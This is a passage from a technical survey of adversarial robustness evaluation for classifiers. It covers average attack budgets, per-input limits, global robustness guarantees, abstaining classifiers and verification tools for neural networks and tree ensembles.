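Developers usually train a network on small batches of examples and attack each batch as they go. With an average budget, how much the attacker should use on one batch depends on how vulnerable all the others are, and their vulnerability changes whenever the network changes. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, estimate the vulnerability of the whole training set from a random tenth of it and give each batch a budget in proportion to that batch's vulnerability.

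They applied this to five CIFAR-10 networks that already resisted per-input attacks, using up to 20 more passes through the training images. Accuracy under an order-2 budget of 8/255 rose by 1.15 to 9.66 points on all five. Per-input robustness rose by 2 to 3 points on the two networks originally trained only on CIFAR-10 images, but fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points on the three originally trained with many additional images. Accuracy without an attack fell by 1.0 to 3.6 points on every network.

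These gains are less certain than they look. The researchers report the best of several training settings for each network and measured robustness with a 2023-type attack. On one of the five networks, before the extra training, that attack left an accuracy of 52.14%, while Le and colleagues' newer attack lowered it to 34.73%. The difference is larger than any of the reported gains. The extra training may have moved the nearest wrong labels further away, or it may only have made them harder for the 2023-type attack to find. Running the newer attack on the retrained networks would help settle this.

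### Changes beyond the per-input limit

An average budget lets the attacker change some inputs by more than δ. In the ten-input example, one change is 1.2, more than twice the per-input limit of 0.5. If the evaluator chose that limit because people would notice anything larger, the flips that required changes of 0.6 or more are not successful attacks. The lower score then measures robustness against a stronger attacker and adds no information about the original one.

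Large changes can also break the assumption that an altered input keeps its correct label. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no image can change by more than 1. A mean budget of 8/255 therefore lets an attacker replace 3% of the test images with pictures of something else while keeping the old labels. At order 2 the share is only 0.1%, which is one reason to prefer the higher order for images.

An attacker who starts with the flips that require the smallest changes has little need for such replacements. The search that Le and colleagues used on the CIFAR-10 network never moves a pixel by more than 32/255. This limit is less than the 54/255 between the closest pair of differently labelled images, but more than half of it, so it doesn't guarantee that the true label stays the same. A viewer might well notice a change of this size but still recognise the object.

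In a more extreme case, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained a network to transform a whole collection of images so that an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier would fail. The classifier's accuracy fell from 87.02% to 24.22%. Two per-input attacks with the same mean squared change reduced it to 61.44% and 41.57%. They say their method makes more meaningful changes to the content of the images, which is a weakness for an evaluator who needs the original labels to remain correct. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of sharing a budget, because the method searches for a different kind of change.

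But the per-input limit is itself only a model, and it fits some attackers poorly. Suppose each of the ten distances is the cost, in hundreds of dollars, of the followers a fraudulent account needs to pass as legitimate. A ring with $500 can get seven of the ten accounts through for $420, including the one that needs no followers. A limit of $50 per account would let only three through, but the ring doesn't have to keep to such a limit. For this attacker, 0.3 is the right score and 0.7 is far too optimistic.

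An attacker's resources behave like an average budget when the attacker can move them freely between inputs and wants as many successes as possible. This is true of wages, advertising money and computing time, and also of queries if the attacker chooses inputs by how many queries each is likely to need. Order 1 is the natural choice if the resources needed are proportional to the size of the change, while order 2 would suit needs that rise with its square. The image experiments set both the order and the budget by convention, without estimating either from the resources attackers use.

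The attacker also needs to know roughly what inputs are coming. An attacker who sees them one at a time can still follow the best plan by altering every input that needs at most 1.2 and leaving the rest, but has to work out that threshold from earlier inputs.

Some limits apply to each input separately, so an attacker cannot offset a large change to one input with small changes to others. A glaring change to one image is just as noticeable after barely visible changes to nine others, because whoever looks at that image hasn't seen the other nine. File-size limits and the requirement that a malicious program still work also apply to each input separately.

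Average budgets can also describe ordinary differences between datasets that no attacker caused. Bai and colleagues (2023) use them to bound accuracy on unseen data, since a new sample lies within some Wasserstein distance of the old one. This could in principle account for a test set that happens to be easy. But halving their bound on the expected distance takes 2ⁿ times as many inputs, where n is the number of values in each input. For the diabetes data, which has eight features, that means 256 times as many patients. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values each, so collecting enough of them is impossible.

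Many real attackers face both kinds of limit. A spammer, for example, has to divide a payroll and keep each message readable. An evaluator can model this by capping each change and also limiting the mean. The attacker then starts with the nearest inputs and works outwards until reaching the cap or running out of budget. The resulting accuracy is the higher of the two scores obtained under each limit alone. With a cap of 0.8 and a mean budget of 0.5, the ten-input classifier scores 0.5, because the attacker reaches the cap before using up the budget. If the cap is also 0.5, the mean budget has no effect and the classifier gets its ordinary score of 0.7.

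## Guarantees over the whole input space

A resilience score still depends on which inputs are in the test set. An evaluator could try to avoid this dependence by seeking a guarantee that holds at every possible input, which researchers call global robustness. Without correct labels, such a guarantee can cover the classifier's stability but not its accuracy.

### Why no useful classifier is stable everywhere

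The simplest global requirement is that the classifier g be stable at every input. If the input space is connected and the attacker can change every feature by up to δ, no classifier that uses more than one label meets this requirement, however small δ is. Any two inputs with different labels can be joined by a sequence of inputs in which each step changes no feature by more than δ. Two consecutive inputs in this sequence must have different labels. The attacker can turn either into the other, so g is unstable at both.

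Some of this instability is correct behaviour. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a university that admits students above a cut-off grade, where two applicants with almost the same grade can get different decisions if the cut-off falls between them. The paper also examines 258 test inputs near which a published tree ensemble changed its label. Requiring stability everywhere would count all 258 against the classifier. At 35 of them, nearby training examples had both labels, so a change was to be expected. At 137, all the nearby examples had the same label, which suggests a fault in the model. The other 86 had too few training examples nearby to tell.

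### Declining to answer near a boundary

In 2021 Leino and colleagues proposed neural networks that can decline to answer. As Calzavara and colleagues describe the idea, the network has an extra output, written ⊥, for inputs too close to a boundary. A classifier is then globally robust if, for any two inputs within a chosen distance of each other,

- both get the same label, or
- at least one of them gets ⊥.

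The boundary becomes a strip of unanswered inputs, too wide for the attacker to cross in one move.

Leino and colleagues train their networks to do this. For a tree classifier that already exists, Calzavara and colleagues get the same effect from S′, the set of inputs that their one-off analysis proves stable. They define a new classifier g′:

g′(x) = g(x) if x lies in S′, and ⊥ otherwise.

If x and z both lie in S′ and the attacker can change x into z, g gives them the same label because it is stable at x. So g′ meets the definition without retraining. A less precise analysis makes S′ smaller, so g′ abstains on more inputs, but the guarantee still holds.

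Because g′ leaves some inputs unanswered, it labels fewer of them correctly than the original classifier does. The original labels a share a of the test inputs correctly, and g′ labels a share r̂. Across the 48 models in the resilience experiments, the median loss, a − r̂, is about 0.04. It is 0.07 for the standard models and 0.03 for those trained with TREANT, but some losses are far larger. The standard depth-5 tree on cod-rna drops from 0.874 to 0.433. The TREANT tree of the same depth on sensorless drops from 1.000 to 0.501, which is about the result if it declined every input from one of two equally common classes.

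The loss in correct answers understates how often g′ declines to answer, since g′ also declines some inputs that g gets wrong. On cod-rna, the depth-5 tree is wrong on 12.6% of inputs, so g′ leaves between 44.1% and 56.7% unanswered. The remaining answers are not necessarily more accurate. If g′ keeps all the wrong ones, 77% of its answers are correct, compared with 87% for g.

An attacker can also force g′ to decline. Take the ten-input example at δ = 0.5, and suppose S′ is the whole stable region. Seven inputs get correct answers, but the attacker can push those at distances 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 into the unanswered strip, because each has a wrong label within 2δ. Only four of the ten inputs keep their correct answers under every attack. That share is a resilience score, because g′ keeps its correct answer at x exactly when all of A(x) lies in S′, which is the test for resilience with A(x) as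 the neighbourhood. Whether forcing a ⊥ helps the attacker depends on how the operator handles it. A malware author gains nothing if the operator quarantines unanswered files, but if the operator lets them through, ⊥ has the same effect as a "benign" label.

In return, no attack in this example can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, even for the inputs at 0.2 and 0.4. Any wrongly labelled version of such an input is within reach of the original, so that version is unstable and gets ⊥.

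This protection requires attacks to be reversible. Suppose a filter labels messages of up to 100 words as spam and longer ones as legitimate, and a spammer can add up to 20 words but not remove any. A 90-word message is unstable because adding words can change its label, so g′ would decline it. But the spammer can send a 110-word version instead. That version is stable because adding more words can't change its label, so g′ labels it legitimate. The operator therefore has to decline every message that this spammer could have made from one with a different label.

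### Verifying chosen properties of security classifiers

Another approach is to choose global properties that a classifier with a decision boundary can satisfy. Chen and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one behind the tree verifier, defined five such properties for security classifiers. Calzavara and colleagues describe each property as a statement about every input, or every combination of inputs, and the resulting outputs. One property, a form of stability, requires similar scores for any two inputs that differ only in a fixed set of features.

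The boundary argument doesn't rule this out, because an attacker who can change only some features can't turn every input into every other. But the property is still very strict, and Calzavara and colleagues say it essentially forbids the classifier from using the features the attacker controls. In the 2021 experiments, only models trained specifically to satisfy the stability check passed it, and training one such ensemble on a dataset of Twitter spam links took three days.

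Monotonicity, which Chandra and colleagues associate with the same group, is often a less burdensome constraint. A classifier is monotonic in a feature if raising that feature, with the others unchanged, never lowers the output. Suppose a higher output means "malicious" and the attacker can only raise features in which the detector is monotonic. Then if the detector catches a file, it also catches every version the attacker can make from it. The attacker can still change a file's classification from benign to malicious, but that doesn't help a malware author. Monotonicity suits features whose relation to the label runs in one direction, and Chandra and colleagues note that many features lack such a relation.

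### Stability only where the classifier is confident

In 2024 Anagha Athavale and five co-authors proposed to require stability only at inputs where a neural network is confident. A network computes a score for each label, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The confidence at x, written conf(x), is the largest of these. For a confidence threshold τ, the requirement is that for every pair of inputs x and z no more than δ apart,

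if conf(x) > τ, then g(x) = g(z).

This is possible because a network's scores change gradually. At a boundary the two leading labels tie, so neither can have a probability above one half. Tree ensembles lack this safeguard because their scores jump at each threshold. Two inputs on either side of a threshold can therefore get different labels, both with high confidence.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, consider the 2024 definition too strict. Suppose a network is 95% sure that a picture shows a dog, and a small change makes it 60% sure of a cat. The 2024 definition counts this as a failure, but an operator who ignores every answer below 80% would never act on the cat label. Their symmetric version therefore applies only when both conf(x) and conf(z) exceed τ. It is the definition of Leino and colleagues with ⊥ in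 place of every low-confidence answer. The 2024 version also protects an operator who acts on every label.

One of their examples shows how much the two versions differ. A classifier with a single feature, x, gives one class the score x and the other the score 0. Its confidence is 0.75 at x = ±ln 3 ≈ ±1.10. With τ = 0.75, the original version holds for δ up to 1.10 and the symmetric version for δ up to 2.20. At δ = 1.5, an attacker can move an input from 1.1 to −0.4, which changes the label but leaves a confidence of only 0.60.

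A value of τ is hard to interpret without knowing how confident the network usually is. Dividing all the scores in this example by ten leaves every label unchanged, so the classifier makes the same mistakes, but both limits on δ become ten times as large. If x only runs from −5 to 5, no input then reaches a confidence of 0.75, so the guarantee applies to no inputs.

### Larger networks in 2026

Proving such a guarantee for a neural network requires reasoning about two inputs at once. The simplest method bounds the output for each input separately and subtracts, which loses precision. If a neuron's value is known only to within 0.5 either way, the difference between two runs could appear to be anywhere from −1 to 1, even when the inputs are identical. Athavale and colleagues' tool, TwoSafe, also tracks a bound on the difference itself, which in this case is 0. If the bounds are too loose to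 decide whether the guarantee holds, TwoSafe divides the set of input pairs and tries again.

The 2024 method had been tested on networks of up to 15 neurons. TwoSafe handled the networks below, with a two-hour time limit per problem.

| Network | Inputs | Neurons | δ | τ | Original definition | Symmetric definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity recognition from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved in 1.4 s | proved in 11 s |
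| | | | 0.01 | 0.9 | no verdict | proved in 11 s |
| | | | 0.01 | 0.6 | no verdict | counterexample in 11 s |
| Particle classification at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | no verdict | proved in 58 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | proved in 6,742 s | proved in 6,355 s |
| | | | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved in 182 s | proved in 146 s |

The result for the activity network is the strongest because the proof covers the entire input space. Each sensor value runs from −1 to 1, so δ = 0.01 is 1/200 of the range. The network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier, so other networks of its size may be harder to verify. The aircraft result is weaker because it covers only a box in which three of the five inputs barely vary. A quick check also found no input in that box that reaches the required confidence, so the guarantee may not apply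 to any input.

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, avoid the boundary problem by constraining outputs rather than labels. For any two inputs in a given box that are at most δ apart, they require a chosen output to differ by no more than a fixed amount. The label may still change if two outputs are nearly tied.

Their program starts with an approximate verifier. If this raises a false alarm, the program picks a neuron and splits the problem into two cases, according to which of the two inputs gives that neuron the higher value. Each case allows tighter bounds, and the program keeps splitting until it has proved every case, found a real counterexample or run out of time. The approximate verifier alone solved 115 of 817 problems, and splitting solved another 204, compared with at most 98 when splitting on the neurons of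 a single run, as earlier methods do. The networks had between 305 and 9,518 neurons, and on the largest the program solved 50 of 156 problems.

These networks are much larger than TwoSafe's, but for images the box is small. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 it contains only images within 2/256 to 12/256 of a chosen one, and the pairs are 1/256 to 3/256 apart. This is closer to resilience than to a global guarantee, because the box corresponds to the neighbourhood N(x) and the distance between the pair corresponds to the attack radius. If the guarantee were about labels, an ordinary verifier could check it one input at a time, at radius δ + ε. Fukuda and colleagues need the pairwise method because they limit the change in an output instead.

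### Measuring the unstable part of a tree ensemble

A yes-or-no verdict over the whole input space is of little use if the answer is nearly always no. Two recent programs for tree ensembles instead measure how much of the space is affected.

*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) measures the share of confidently labelled input space that is stable. Every combination of leaves in an ensemble covers a box with a single label and confidence. A point in one box is unstable if it lies within the attacker's reach of a box with a different label. The program, BoxQTE, finds all pairs of boxes that create unstable regions and adds up the volumes of those regions, counting overlaps only once.

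The program can also report bounds before it finishes. Suppose the space has a volume of 100. The program has found 20 to be below the confidence threshold, has fully examined another 60 above it and found 6 of those unstable, and has not yet examined the remaining 20. Counting the unexamined volume as above the threshold but unstable gives a lower bound of (60 − 6)/80, or 67.5%, and counting it as above the threshold and stable gives an upper bound of (80 − 6)/80, or 92.5%.

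BoxQTE found the exact share within ten minutes in all 25 settings tested, which covered five datasets and used ensembles of 50 boosted trees of depth 3. It took 40 to 541 seconds for attacks that changed each numerical feature by up to a tenth of its range. A method adapted from neural networks, which repeatedly halves regions containing a counterexample, finished at most nine of the 25 settings. BoxQTE's running time rises steeply with ensemble size.

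When BoxQTE runs without a confidence threshold, the boxes it finds make up the entire unstable region, which is what a resilience test requires. An evaluator who saved these boxes could in principle test the resilience of a 50-tree ensemble, whereas the largest ensemble that Calzavara and colleagues timed had 17 trees.

XCount, the program that Naik and colleagues built in 2026, counts sensitive cells instead of measuring volume. In the tests, a cell was sensitive if moving one feature across one threshold could change the output by more than a set amount. XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems within 30 minutes each, while the next best method solved 721. It solved fewer than half of the problems in which the ensemble had more than 400 distinct thresholds.

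The sensitive share of cells can differ a lot from the sensitive share of volume. Naik and colleagues illustrate their method with two trees that split one feature at 3 and 4 and another at 2 and 3. The splits create nine cells, two of which (22%) are sensitive. If both features run from 0 to 10, those two cells cover only 8% of the area. Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space, but whether a model passes could depend on whether the regulator uses the share of cells or of volume.

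Chandra and colleagues look only for label changes that are probably errors. They define a glitch as a case where a small, steady increase in one feature changes the label and then changes it back, as when a university rejects grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts 8.65. A sensible cut-off produces no glitches, so a classifier can have a decision boundary and still pass this test. In a breast cancer model, they found a narrow range where the predicted risk dropped sharply and rose again as one measure of cell shape increased, and three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch is NP-complete, but their search handled most ensembles of up to 1,000 trees of depth 8 within about an hour and a half. The search can show that a glitch exists, but it doesn't measure how often inputs fall in the affected range.

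### Whole-space guarantees compared with resilience

The unstable share of the input volume can differ greatly from the unstable share of likely inputs. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 1 and a tree has a single threshold at 0.5. An attacker with δ = 0.2 makes 40% of the volume unstable, but hardly any real inputs lie there if the classes are well separated on that feature, and nearly all of them do if the inputs cluster around the threshold. Volume becomes a very poor guide to the stability of likely inputs when there are many features. The sensorless data has 48 features, and the region where every feature is in the middle 90% of its range makes up only 0.6% of the volume. Almost all of the rest consists of combinations of extreme values that a real motor may never produce.

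Resilience has the opposite weakness, because it covers only a small part of the input space. The diabetes test set has 154 patients and eight features, and at ε = 0.01 their neighbourhoods together cover about four trillionths of the space. Real patients also occupy a tiny part of that space, but the next one may still fall outside every neighbourhood already tested.

The case for a global guarantee is strongest when the test set poorly represents future inputs, either because the data are changing or because attackers choose their own starting inputs. But even a guarantee that covers most of the input space gives little protection against such attackers. On a credit dataset, BoxQTE found that changing an applicant's age could not alter the label in 99.96% of the input space, then drew almost a million counterexamples from the remaining 0.04% in less than five seconds. A classifier that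 can decline to answer does better against these attackers because its guarantee has no exceptions, but they can still start from an input that it confidently gets wrong.

Resilience is better suited to judging an existing classifier on the inputs it was built for. It measures accuracy as well as stability, and it doesn't require a ⊥ output or a meaningful confidence score. It also often takes less computation. When an ordinary verifier at a larger radius is enough, the evaluator can use tools that, according to Athavale and colleagues, handle networks with thousands of neurons. The largest network in their own global tests had 500.

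For tree classifiers an evaluator can have some of both, because the analysis finds S′ without data and the evaluator can then check data against it. Checking whether an input lies in S′ doesn't require its correct label, so an operator can run the check on live traffic as well as on a test set. If the share of inputs outside S′ rises from 5% to 20% in a week, either the data have changed or someone is sending inputs close to the boundary. The operator can detect this rise before anyone labels the inputs.
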